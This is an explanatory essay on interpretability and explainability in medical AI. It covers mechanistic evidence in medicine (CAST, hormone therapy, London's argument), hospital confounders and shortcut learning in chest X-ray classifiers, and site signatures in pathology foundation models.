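For decades, many doctors and childcare books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, usually on the grounds that a baby lying on its back might choke on vomit. This sounded sensible, but researchers later found that sudden infant death was more common among babies who slept on their fronts. After campaigns in the 1990s to have parents put babies to sleep on their backs, such deaths fell by about half or more in several countries.

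Plausible errors are harder to catch because they don't prompt anyone to investigate. The pneumonia model may have one in its term for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The curve shows a low risk for readings below 30 and a higher risk for readings from 50 to 200. A doctor would probably approve it at a glance, because doctors know that high levels can be a sign of kidney damage, heart failure or bleeding in the gut.

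Most patients, however, have a recorded level of zero. Cooper and colleagues explain in the 1997 paper that the database used zero for both normal and missing results. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors typically didn't order the test for patients who looked healthy. Part of the low risk at zero would then come from the doctor's impression of the patient, not from the urea level. If a hospital used the model before testing a patient's blood, the missing result could lower the risk score of someone who was seriously ill.

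The heart-rate curve had the same problem but was easier to catch, because it looked strange. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the researchers found that the database had stored every rate in that range as zero.

Medical knowledge can make a false pattern more convincing, because an expert can think of a cause for almost any pattern. The age curve in the pneumonia model has a small jump at 67 and another at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first might reflect retirement, which can change people's activity and health insurance, and that the second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. But they say the second jump may also be an artefact of the model, and they propose training it on other patients to see whether the jump persists. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) finds that equally accurate additive models can learn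 different or even contradictory curves from the same data, and an expert might find a convincing explanation for each curve.

### Whether doctors agree on what is a bad reason

*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) tested how well doctors can review a readable model. Twelve doctors at a German university hospital looked at graphs of eight terms from a model that predicts death in hospital after admission to intensive care. The researchers had chosen four terms that followed medical knowledge and four that contradicted it. The doctors judged whether statements about the graphs were true, for example that a breathing rate of about 20 carried the lowest risk. They also decided whether to keep each term in the model.

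The doctors judged 83% of the statements correctly, where guessing would have given about 50%, and typically felt certain that they understood the graphs. But they disagreed about which terms went against medical knowledge and should be left out. The researchers had expected some disagreement because the question leaves a lot of room for interpretation. It is still a problem for the argument that doctors can use explanations to check recommendations against medical knowledge, because whether a reason counted as bad depended on which doctor was reading it.

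A group can reduce this problem by agreeing on its standards first. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, did this with a model that predicts whether patients will need to return to intensive care within three days. Two senior physicians and the model's developer listed the kinds of problem that could justify removing a term, then checked each term in the model. After this review, the model had an AUC of 0.68, about the same as a black-box model's 0.67, though neither is very accurate.

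These figures cannot show whether the team removed the right terms. The test patients came from the same hospital as the training patients, so a pattern produced by the hospital's treatment practices would look equally accurate in both groups. In the pneumonia project, deleting the asthma term might even have lowered the AUC slightly, because the test patients with asthma had also received hospital treatment. The edited model could still have been safer for deciding whom to send home.

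## Mechanism: when knowing why matters in medicine

The doctors who reviewed the asthma rule worked out why asthma patients so often survived pneumonia, so they knew the pattern would not hold for patients who stayed at home without prompt hospital treatment. They had found a mechanism, the chain of causes by which one thing brings about another. This one involved hospital practice, but most mechanisms in medicine are biological.

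An association found in one group of patients may fail in another, and knowing the mechanism can help a doctor predict where. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, give the example of benoxaprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug. It worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, but killed a number of elderly patients once doctors began prescribing it routinely. The liver breaks benoxaprofen down, and frail old people have reduced liver function. Anyone who considered this could have suspected the danger without a trial in that age group.

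Knowing the mechanism can also help a doctor decide what to do. Some strokes happen because a clot blocks an artery in the brain, others because an artery bursts. Aspirin makes blood less likely to clot, so it helps after a blockage and may do harm after a bleed. A brain scan shows which has happened. A doctor who knew only the average outcome for stroke patients on aspirin would have no reason to check the scan before prescribing it.

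A classifier learns associations from one set of patients, and a doctor has to decide whether they hold for the person in front of her. She would understandably want to know what explains them. But doctors have often used treatments without knowing their mechanisms, and philosophers disagree about whether they should.

### Correlation, mechanism and trials

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that causal claims in medicine rest on two kinds of evidence. Researchers must show that the supposed cause makes a difference to how often the effect occurs, usually by comparing groups of people. They must also show that a mechanism links the two, because a correlation with no plausible mechanism is probably spurious. For instance, areas with more storks may have more births, but no plausible mechanism links storks to births.

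They argue partly from history. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, found that far fewer mothers died of childbed fever when doctors disinfected their hands. Many colleagues rejected the finding, arguably because germ theory did not yet exist to explain it. Doctors were also slow to accept that smoking causes lung cancer and that bacteria cause ulcers. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, draws the opposite lesson from these cases, arguing that mothers went on dying because doctors wanted a mechanism when the death rates should have been enough to persuade them.

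Howick's position is close to that of evidence-based medicine, a movement that since the early 1990s has pressed doctors to base treatment on the best available studies. The movement's rankings of evidence put randomised trials at the top, and Howick points out that an influential ranking from 2008 omits mechanistic reasoning. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment at random, so the groups should be alike in everything else, including things nobody has measured. If more of the treated patients survive, the treatment is the likely reason, and the researchers can conclude this without knowing how it works. Howick calls the mechanism in such a study mostly a "black box".

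Hormone replacement therapy shows why random assignment matters. Researchers compared 2,656 women who took oestrogen with 3,437 who did not, and over ten years or more the women taking it seemed less likely to die. There was also a plausible mechanism, since oestrogen appeared to lower blood fats, widen blood vessels and make clots less likely. In 2002, however, a large randomised trial found more heart disease, strokes and breast cancer among women taking hormones. In the earlier data, women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Since hormones don't prevent murder, the two groups had probably differed in other ways from the start.

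Williamson has told Howick that this criticism misreads him. Williamson says he asks only for evidence that some mechanism exists, not for a detailed account of it, and that a randomised trial could supply that evidence. Howick replies that a trial could do this only if one already assumes that every real effect has a mechanism. If Williamson's reading is right, much of the disagreement disappears, because one good trial could meet both requirements. But the thesis would then give a doctor no particular reason to ask how a treatment works.

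The hardest cases for Howick are trials with absurd results. In 2000 a researcher took the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996, chose half of them at random, and had someone pray for their recovery. Those patients had had shorter fevers and hospital stays than the others, years before the prayer. Most people would reject this result because causes do not come after their effects. Howick thinks the trial's weaknesses are enough to reject it. Deaths did not differ significantly, the other differences were tiny, and a researcher who measures many outcomes will find some that differ by luck. All of that is true, but readers probably looked for those weaknesses because they already knew the result was impossible. They might have scrutinized the same figures less if the treatment had been a new antibiotic.

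Howick does accept mechanistic reasoning when the chain has no obvious gaps and allows for the body's complexity. His example is an unusually short chain for medicine. A large goitre, or swollen thyroid gland, can press on the windpipe. Studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, so it should help patients breathe. Researchers ran a trial anyway and found that it did, and Howick wonders whether the trial was ethical.

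### The drugs that stopped the extra beats

After a heart attack, damaged muscle can set off extra beats in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Survivors who have many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors were widely prescribing drugs that reduced the extra beats, believing this would prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this belief in heart-attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms from them. Patients first took one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) to see whether the beats subsided. Of 2,309 patients recruited by March 1989, 1,727 responded, and only these were randomly assigned to receive either the drug that had worked or a placebo. A drug had therefore already reduced the extra beats of everyone in the comparison, as the theory required.

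*Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos (3.0%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths and cardiac arrests from abnormal rhythms, but there were 33 of these on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. In the final count, reported in NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients had died on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo.

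Testing of moricizine continued in a second trial, which also ended early. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) attributes the early end to excess deaths in the first 14 days of treatment. Over the longer term there were 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from abnormal rhythms on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Howick cites an estimate that drugs of this type killed more people each year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War.

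When the full results came out in 1991, the investigators still could not say why the drugs had killed people. The likely reason is that flecainide also slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues explain in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) that this signal already travels unevenly through muscle that is short of blood. Slowing it further can let it circle back and trigger muscle that has just recovered, which starts a dangerous rhythm.

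Two later findings fit this account. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that the drugs in the trial multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 among patients whose type of heart attack tends to leave living muscle short of blood, and by 1.7 among the others. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes experiments in which flecainide caused abnormal rhythms in dogs at ordinary treatment levels if part of the heart had just lost its blood supply. In dogs with healed heart attacks, it took a concentration about 20 times higher to cause them.

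The original reasoning was right that the drugs suppressed the beats, but it left out another effect they had. Such omissions are hard to guard against, because a doctor can check only the effects she knows about.

*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) describes the philosopher Bennett Holman's account, which blames the drug companies more than the theory. Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the idea that extra beats lead to sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed to have them suppressed. Companies then helped to organise a conference to decide what proof the US drug regulator should require, and its chairman, whom they supported, steered discussion away from the doubts. The regulator accepted a reduction in extra beats as sufficient evidence. If Holman is right, some of the people who knew the mechanism best were among the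 cautious, so CAST is weaker evidence against mechanistic reasoning than Howick supposes, although it still took the trial to settle the matter.

Mechanisms also matter when doctors decide which patients a trial result applies to. After CAST, they largely stopped giving flecainide to anyone with structural heart disease, a much broader group than the recent heart-attack survivors in the trial. Karakasis and colleagues argue that if poor blood supply to the heart was the problem, some patients with stable disease may be able to take the drug safely. In one series of 348 patients on flecainide, ten-year survival was similar in those with and without narrowed arteries. But in a larger group, patients with obstructed arteries did considerably worse on flecainide and related drugs than on an alternative. None of these patients were randomly assigned their drug, and Karakasis and colleagues think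 the evidence justifies new trials but not a change in practice.

This is a modest role, and Howick and colleagues doubt that mechanisms can usually do more. Researchers have to study a new group to know that a mechanism works the same way in it, and by then they may hardly need the original trial. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. The difficulty is real, but the benoxaprofen case shows that partial knowledge can be enough for a warning. Jeffrey Aronson, one of the three, later joined Williamson and others in a more favourable assessment, *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* (Aronson, La Caze and colleagues, 2018). It argues that such evidence is central to setting doses, assessing harms and judging which patients a result applies to, even though drugs have almost always been tested in randomised trials.

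### London's argument against requiring explanations

In 2019 Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, used this history to argue that hospitals should not insist on explainable AI. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus and no trend towards one. The opponents of a requirement cited London most prominently.

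London thinks that people who want explanations picture an expert such as a structural engineer. An engineer can say why a bridge will stand, because the relevant forces and materials are well understood. Mechanisms in medicine are rarely understood that well. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for over fifty years, and why it works is still uncertain. Other writers cited in Blackman and Veerapen's review give paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and stomach surgery for obesity as further examples.

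When doctors did have a theory, acting on it sometimes harmed patients. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes the breast along with the chest muscles and nearby lymph nodes. They believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but a series of clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

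London adds that doctors' own judgement is largely opaque. They adjust treatments for a patient's age or other illnesses using associations learned from experience, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be the ones they acted on. He writes that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions "are commonplace in medicine". A hospital that rejects a more accurate system because nobody can explain it is therefore applying a standard that much of medicine does not meet, and some patients will go undiagnosed as a result.

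London thinks developers should test a system for one specified task, on data from varied settings, and compare it with usual care in trials that measure patient outcomes, so that hospitals do not have to take its accuracy on trust. People disagree about how far such testing can replace explanation. London applies the same idea to the asthma case. In his view, the model was right about who dies under usual care, and the mistake would be using it to decide who needs care. That is a fair description, but the researchers noticed the difference only because they could read the rule.

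The history is sound, and it refutes the claim that doctors may never act without knowing why something works. Whether it carries over to AI is less clear, because the comparison with lithium conflates two kinds of ignorance. A doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it acts on the brain, but she knows what is in the tablet, and the tablet is the same in every hospital. A doctor who uses a black box doesn't know what the system is responding to. If a pneumonia classifier has relied on the word PORTABLE, it may fail at a hospital that prints something else on its X-rays. London's examples show that medicine can manage without an explanation of the disease or the treatment, but they give much weaker support to managing without an explanation of the model.

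One critic in the review argues that a doctor prescribing lithium knows what she took into account, and could hold back if the trials had included hardly anyone of her patient's age. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can do this with a black box too, by comparing her patient with the people in its training data. That works for age or ethnicity if the developers publish the figures, but not for a difference that nobody thought to record, such as how a hospital labels its X-rays.

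Other critics object that trial results generalize less well for AI systems than for drugs. They cite a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development. In a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the photographs unusable. Blackman and Veerapen regard this as a fault in the system and its training data, which an explanation would not have fixed. They are right about the lighting, and a local test would have exposed the problem. But the example still weakens the comparison with drugs, because patients in Bangkok and Boston process aspirin in much the same way, while a classifier also depends on the camera, the room and the staff. One good trial of a classifier is therefore weaker evidence for other hospitals.

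Another objection is that accurate output may not make patients healthier, since people may ignore it or respond badly to it, as with the cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen. A high AUC can mislead in the same way as the number of extra beats in CAST, which was also an easily measured, intermediate sign of success rather than the outcome that mattered. This is an objection to approving a system on its accuracy figures alone, but not to the position of London, who asks for trials with patient outcomes for much the same reason.

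### What causes an output and what causes a disease

London also worries that explanations will encourage doctors to see causes where there are only associations. In one of his examples, a model predicts which patients will return to hospital, and a negative cocaine test is associated with a higher risk. Perhaps doctors order the test mainly for patients who already worry them. Whatever the reason, knowing that the model uses the test result doesn't help a doctor work out how to keep patients out of hospital.

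An experienced doctor will not make the trainee's mistake in the sepsis example from CHAI, but she can make a subtler one. If an explanation tool lists low blood pressure as the main reason for an alert, she may conclude that sepsis caused the low pressure and treat the patient urgently. This is good medical reasoning, but the tool has shown only that the reading raised the score. The reading could have raised the score just as much if the patient were dehydrated or had taken too many blood-pressure tablets.

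The list of factors also does not show what to treat. Raising the patient's blood pressure might lower the score, but the infection would remain without antibiotics.

Some explanation methods do identify causes, but only causes of the model's output. One tool, ReX, looks for the parts of an image that are enough by themselves to make a model give its answer. CHAI describes its use on a model that detects a type of brain cancer. In one scan, the area ReX picked out matched the tumour well. In another, the model was again correct, but ReX picked out the patient's eyeball, which had caused the classification but not the cancer. According to CHAI, SHAP and LIME, two common methods for producing lists of weighted factors, do not support even this limited causal claim.

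Painting over part of an X-ray and running the classifier again is an experiment on the classifier. To learn what causes an illness, researchers have to change something in patients, or find a situation that comes close to such an experiment.

### From a pattern to a biological marker

An association found by a model may still give biologists something new to investigate if the model predicts an outcome well and a faithful explanation shows that it relies on a feature nobody had connected with the disease. Blackman and Veerapen include scientific discovery among the nine themes of the debate, and they record the objection that people will build false mechanisms on such findings. The hormone story suggests how easily researchers find a plausible pathway once they have a correlation to explain.

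Researchers can go far in confirming a marker before anyone knows its mechanism, as a recent example from pancreatic cancer shows. Qi, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe the marker in *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, and Hendifar and colleagues published the�original work the same year. Hendifar's team compared two families of first treatment for advanced disease, one based on fluoropyrimidines and the other on gemcitabine. They used computer analysis of stained slides from pre-treatment biopsies to predict which family would help a given patient more. They developed the marker on 178 patients and tested it on 299 others.

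The marker also worked in the new patients. How the two treatments compared depended on the patient's marker group, both for overall survival and for the time until the patient died or needed another treatment. This is a stricter test than predicting who will live longest, because a marker could predict survival without helping doctors choose a drug.

The patients had not been randomly assigned to treatments, however. The team weighted them to make the groups comparable, but weighting can correct only for recorded differences, and the women who took hormones had differed in ways that were hard to record. A trial that assigned the drugs at random within each marker group would deal with this problem. To find the mechanism, biologists would need to identify in the laboratory what the pattern on the slides reflects in the tumour, alter it, and check whether the drugs then worked differently.

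## Spurious correlations: how a model comes to rely on the wrong signal

A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the data but does not come from the disease, such as the link between the word PORTABLE and pneumonia. Researchers call it a shortcut once a trained model relies on it. Ordinary training is enough to cause this reliance, even if nobody makes a mistake.

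### Why training strengthens any feature that predicts the label

The usual measure of a classifier's error during training is called cross-entropy:

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is the label (1 for pneumonia, 0 for no pneumonia) and p is the classifier's output. An output of 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.11 if the label is pneumonia and 2.30 if it is not, so confident errors add the largest penalties.

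In logistic regression, which the pneumonia project also used, training changes the weight w of a feature x after each X-ray by

Δw = η (y − p) x

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose x is 1 when the image contains the word PORTABLE and 0 when it doesn't, and the classifier starts by giving every patient a 10% chance of pneumonia. If 34% of the images with the word have the label "pneumonia", then y − p averages 0.24 over those images, and the weight goes up. It tends to keep going up until the outputs for those images average about 34%.

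The formula would be the same if x stood for fluid in the lung. It depends only on whether a feature is present when the output is too low or too high, not on whether the feature is medical. Deep networks, which have many layers of parameters, learn by an extension of this rule.

Neural networks also tend to learn easy features first. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) calls this "simplicity bias". The word PORTABLE has the same letters in roughly the same place on every image that has it, so a network needs only a few changes to detect it. Pneumonia can appear in any part of either lung, it can be faint or dense, and the ribs or heart may partly hide it. Many parameters in several layers have to change together before the network gets better at finding it.

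By that time, the word has already reduced the error. Where p has moved closer to y, y − p is smaller, and the image has less effect on the parameters. Learning what pneumonia looks like would then reduce the error by less.

Testing a classifier on images kept out of training can show that it has memorised individual patients, because it will do badly on new ones. But developers usually pick the test images at random from the same collection, and then the test doesn't reveal a shortcut. PORTABLE is correlated with pneumonia in those images too, so relying on it raises the score.

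### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how much differences between hospitals can distort a classifier's results. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a standard image network on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept 20% of the patients at each of these two sites for testing. They used the Indiana images for external validation, which means testing a model on patients from places that supplied none of its training data.

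About 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, since most of its X-rays came from portable machines on the wards, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Labelling also differed, as the software that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

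The hospital was therefore a confounder, a third factor that influences both the feature and the outcome and so makes them correlate. It affected how an image looked and how likely the image was to have the label. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify an image's hospital system, and it was right for over 99.9% of test images from NIH (22,050 of 22,062) and Mount Sinai (8,386 of 8,388), and for 95.6% of those from Indiana.

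A pneumonia classifier could cut its average cross-entropy by about a third just by identifying the hospital. Across NIH and Mount Sinai together, 10.3% of images were labeled with pneumonia. Predicting that probability for every image gives an average cross-entropy of 0.331. Predicting 34.2% for Mount Sinai images and 1.2% for NIH images lowers it to 0.224.

The same counts give the AUC of a ranking that puts every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and ignores what the images show. Of the 15,868 images with pneumonia, 14,515 (91.5%) came from Mount Sinai. Of the 138,648 without it, 110,767 (79.9%) came from NIH. Among random pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without:

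- In 73.1% (0.915 × 0.799), the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so the ranking is right.
- In 1.7%, it is the other way round, and the ranking is wrong.
- In the remaining 25.2%, both images are from the same hospital (18.4% Mount Sinai, 6.8% NIH). These are ties, which count as half right.

The AUC is 0.731 + 0.252 / 2 = 0.857. Zech and colleagues report 0.861 because they used only the test images, where the mix was slightly different. By the usual standards, a model with this AUC would look like a good pneumonia detector.

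Their trained classifiers had the following AUCs:

| Test images | Trained on NIH | Trained on Mount Sinai | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.717 | 0.733 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.695 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | 0.773 | 0.862 | 0.931 |
| Indiana | 0.725 | 0.756 | 0.815 |

Training on both hospitals barely helped at Mount Sinai and slightly lowered the AUC at NIH. But when the researchers pooled both hospitals' test images, the same classifier's AUC rose to 0.931. The pairs above can account for the increase. If the classifier always ranked Mount Sinai images above NIH ones, and did as well within each hospital as the table shows, its AUC on the pooled images would be 0.731 + (0.184 × 0.805) + (0.068 × 0.733) = 0.929.

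This close match does not prove that the classifier used the hospital. A very ill patient on a New York ward and a healthy outpatient might be easy to tell apart by their lungs. Zech and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that varied only the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals. They assembled five collections of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and a 5% pneumonia rate. In one collection the rate was the same at both hospitals, and in the others they made it unequal by choosing which patients to include. The column for ranking by hospital alone can be calculated from the percentages.

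| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Classifier's AUC, same two hospitals | Classifier's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the classifier did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals where it was trained. The more unequal the rates, the better it did at those hospitals, but this advantage disappeared in Indiana. The collections differed in little besides these rates, so the classifier must have learned to use which hospital a case came from.

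The evidence that the shortcut made the classifier worse in Indiana is weaker. Only 39 Indiana images had the pneumonia label, so the AUC of 0.641 could plausibly be from 0.55 to 0.73, and the balanced classifier's 0.732 from 0.65 to 0.82. In the main results, the classifier trained on both hospitals did better in Indiana than the classifiers trained on only one, perhaps because it had seen more varied images. The clearest harm is that its AUC of 0.931 would lead a new hospital to expect too much of it. When Zech and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the classifier raised false alarms for 29% of the pneumonia-free images in the pooled test set, but for 77% of those from Indiana and 77% of those from NIH alone.

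### Traces of treatment

Treatment, like differences between hospitals, can create spurious correlations. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, happens when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. Many images labeled "pneumothorax" therefore show patients whose doctors have already found and treated it.

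*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) cases it had missed had no drain. He then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

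This is the reverse of what a hospital needs, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless. Patients who arrive at an emergency department with a collapsed lung have no drain yet, so the classifier performs worst on them.

A small collapse that needs no drain is probably also harder to see, which could explain the difference in AUC. But *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that, in two collections of X-rays, a classifier gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with a drain, even when the patient did not have a collapsed lung. This makes it less likely that harder-to-see collapses explain the whole difference.

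External validation may miss this kind of shortcut, because hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains. Zech and colleagues point out that a classifier relying on a common medical practice could do well at many new hospitals and still be of little use to doctors.

### Marks left by staff and machines

Radiology staff often place a small metal token on the patient during an X-ray to mark the left or right side. The tokens at NIH looked different from those elsewhere, and they strongly influenced the network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Ink could have a similar effect in dermatology if doctors draw around suspicious moles before photographing them.

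Cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions and tested how well each one identified the hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of about 36 regions per image could individually identify it with at least 95% certainty. The network was probably detecting subtle effects of the scanner, the image processing or the hospital's file compression, which can appear across the whole image.

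This matters for the argument from checking, which requires that a doctor can recognise a bad reason. She would easily see that a metal token is a bad reason for diagnosing pneumonia. But she has no medical term for a scanner's effects on an image, and they also appear over the lungs, so a heat map of them could look plausible.

### The process of care

Hospitals' decisions about who gets which test, when, and on which machine also leave traces in the data, and restricting a classifier to one hospital does not remove them. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a classifier could have used the department as a shortcut for predicting it.

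Zech and colleagues worked out the reason only afterwards, by looking through the images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers. The emergency department's images also had distinctive text on them and were stored with the colours inverted, so that air looked white.

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) found the same problem in a model that predicted hip fractures. Its predictions drew on facts about the patients and their care.

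Patient records contain similar traces. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that hospitals usually take blood early in the morning so that results are ready for doctors' rounds three or four hours later. A test at another time often means that someone is worried about the patient. The time a doctor orders a laboratory test can predict death, sometimes better than the result does. Such patterns can mislead researchers as well as models. Part of an apparent daily biological rhythm in critically ill patients' glucose levels arose because staff tested the sicker patients more often.

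A model that relies on the timing of tests may be accurate as long as doctors don't change when they order them. Its warning would still be less informative than it appears, because it partly reflects what the doctor already suspected. The asthma rule similarly arose from hospital practice.

### Patient attributes

A model may also link a disease to a patient's sex, age or ethnicity. Müller and Berens (2026) created such a link on purpose in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They trained a network to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) using chest X-rays selected so that the patient's sex matched the label in 95% of cases. The network had an AUC of 0.79 on the ordinary test images, but only 0.46, worse than guessing, on images where the link was reversed.

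That fall shows that the network relied on sex, not just that it could detect it. To show the difference, Müller and Berens also trained a network on a rebalanced version of the same images. They repeated the rarer combinations of sex and disease until these were as common as the others. They then predicted the patient's sex from the numbers each network used internally to detect effusion. Their predictions were right 85% of the time for the original network and 67% for the rebalanced one, where guessing would give 50%. The rebalanced network still held some information about sex, but its AUC on the reversed images was 0.84.

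A second test separated the two even more clearly. The researchers added an artificial pattern to eye scans, then trained networks to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in those scans. After rebalancing, they could still read the pattern from the network 80% of the time, down from 84%. Yet the AUC on reversed images rose from 0.74 to 0.90, although it varied considerably between training runs.

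Relying on a patient attribute isn't always wrong. Many diseases are more common in older people, and doctors rightly take age into account. Boland and colleagues note that some removal methods assume a feature is entirely irrelevant to the task, which may not be true. Whether age is a shortcut depends on why it predicts the label. The link will probably hold elsewhere if older patients in a collection have more disease because they are older, but probably not if one hospital supplied most of the older patients and also labelled disease more liberally.

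### Hospital signatures in large pretrained models

The networks in the NIH and Mount Sinai studies were small by today's standards. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large model that someone else has trained on a huge collection of images, usually without labels. In pathology, the foundation model converts each small patch of a tissue slide into a long list of numbers, and patches in which it detects similar features get similar lists. A developer can then train a simple classifier on these lists with far fewer labelled examples.

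Laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan tissue. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain that these differences end up in the lists because training without labels favours any structure that recurs in the images, and a laboratory's stain recurs as reliably as a type of cell.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 patches of tissue with five types of cancer from five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar lists of numbers, and calculated a robustness index:

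R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

A value above 1 means that cancer type matters more than the centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 was at the low end, at 0.74. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's lists identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83%.

de Jong and colleagues also examined whether this affected diagnoses. They had a simple classifier assign each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, then looked at the neighbours behind its wrong answers. If the centre made no difference, about 20% of them should have come from the same centre as the patch. For the nearest such neighbours in Phikon-v2, it was more than 95%. The classifier was confusing two cancers because the slides came from the same place.

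Newer tests have found the same weakness in more models. In June 2026 BIFOLD, a machine-learning institute in Berlin, announced a *Nature Communications* study of 20 pathology models. The hospital an image came from could be identified from the models' lists of numbers with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier confidently labeled a clearly malignant patch normal because it had associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

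Being able to identify the hospital is not the same as relying on it, and Grisi and colleagues propose a measure that compares the two signals directly. For each patch, they calculate the average distance d₁ to the five most similar patches with the same tissue type from other hospitals. They also calculate the average distance d₂ to the five most similar patches with a different tissue type from the same hospital. The margin is

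(d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

The margin is positive when tissue counts for more than the hospital, and negative when the hospital counts for more. On slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, the typical margin was positive for 13 of 20 models and negative for seven, but every model had some patches with negative margins. Virchow2 and one other model had the highest typical margin, 0.20, which means that the misleading patches from the same hospital were about 1.5 times as far away as the matching ones from other hospitals. About one in eight of Virchow2's patches still had a zero or negative margin, compared with 99% for Hibou-L, the worst model.

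Classifiers built on models with higher margins also lost less accuracy to a shortcut. Grisi and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers on collections in which they gradually strengthened the link between hospital and tissue type. The hospital could also be identified about 91% of the time using a model trained only on ordinary photographs, so the signature does not depend on training with pathology images.

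Other results are more encouraging. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, find that foundation models cope better than older networks with changed images and new sources, but that making the models larger brings diminishing returns. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an earlier comparison of 20 models in which those trained on more data tended to be more robust, so more varied training images may help more than extra parameters.

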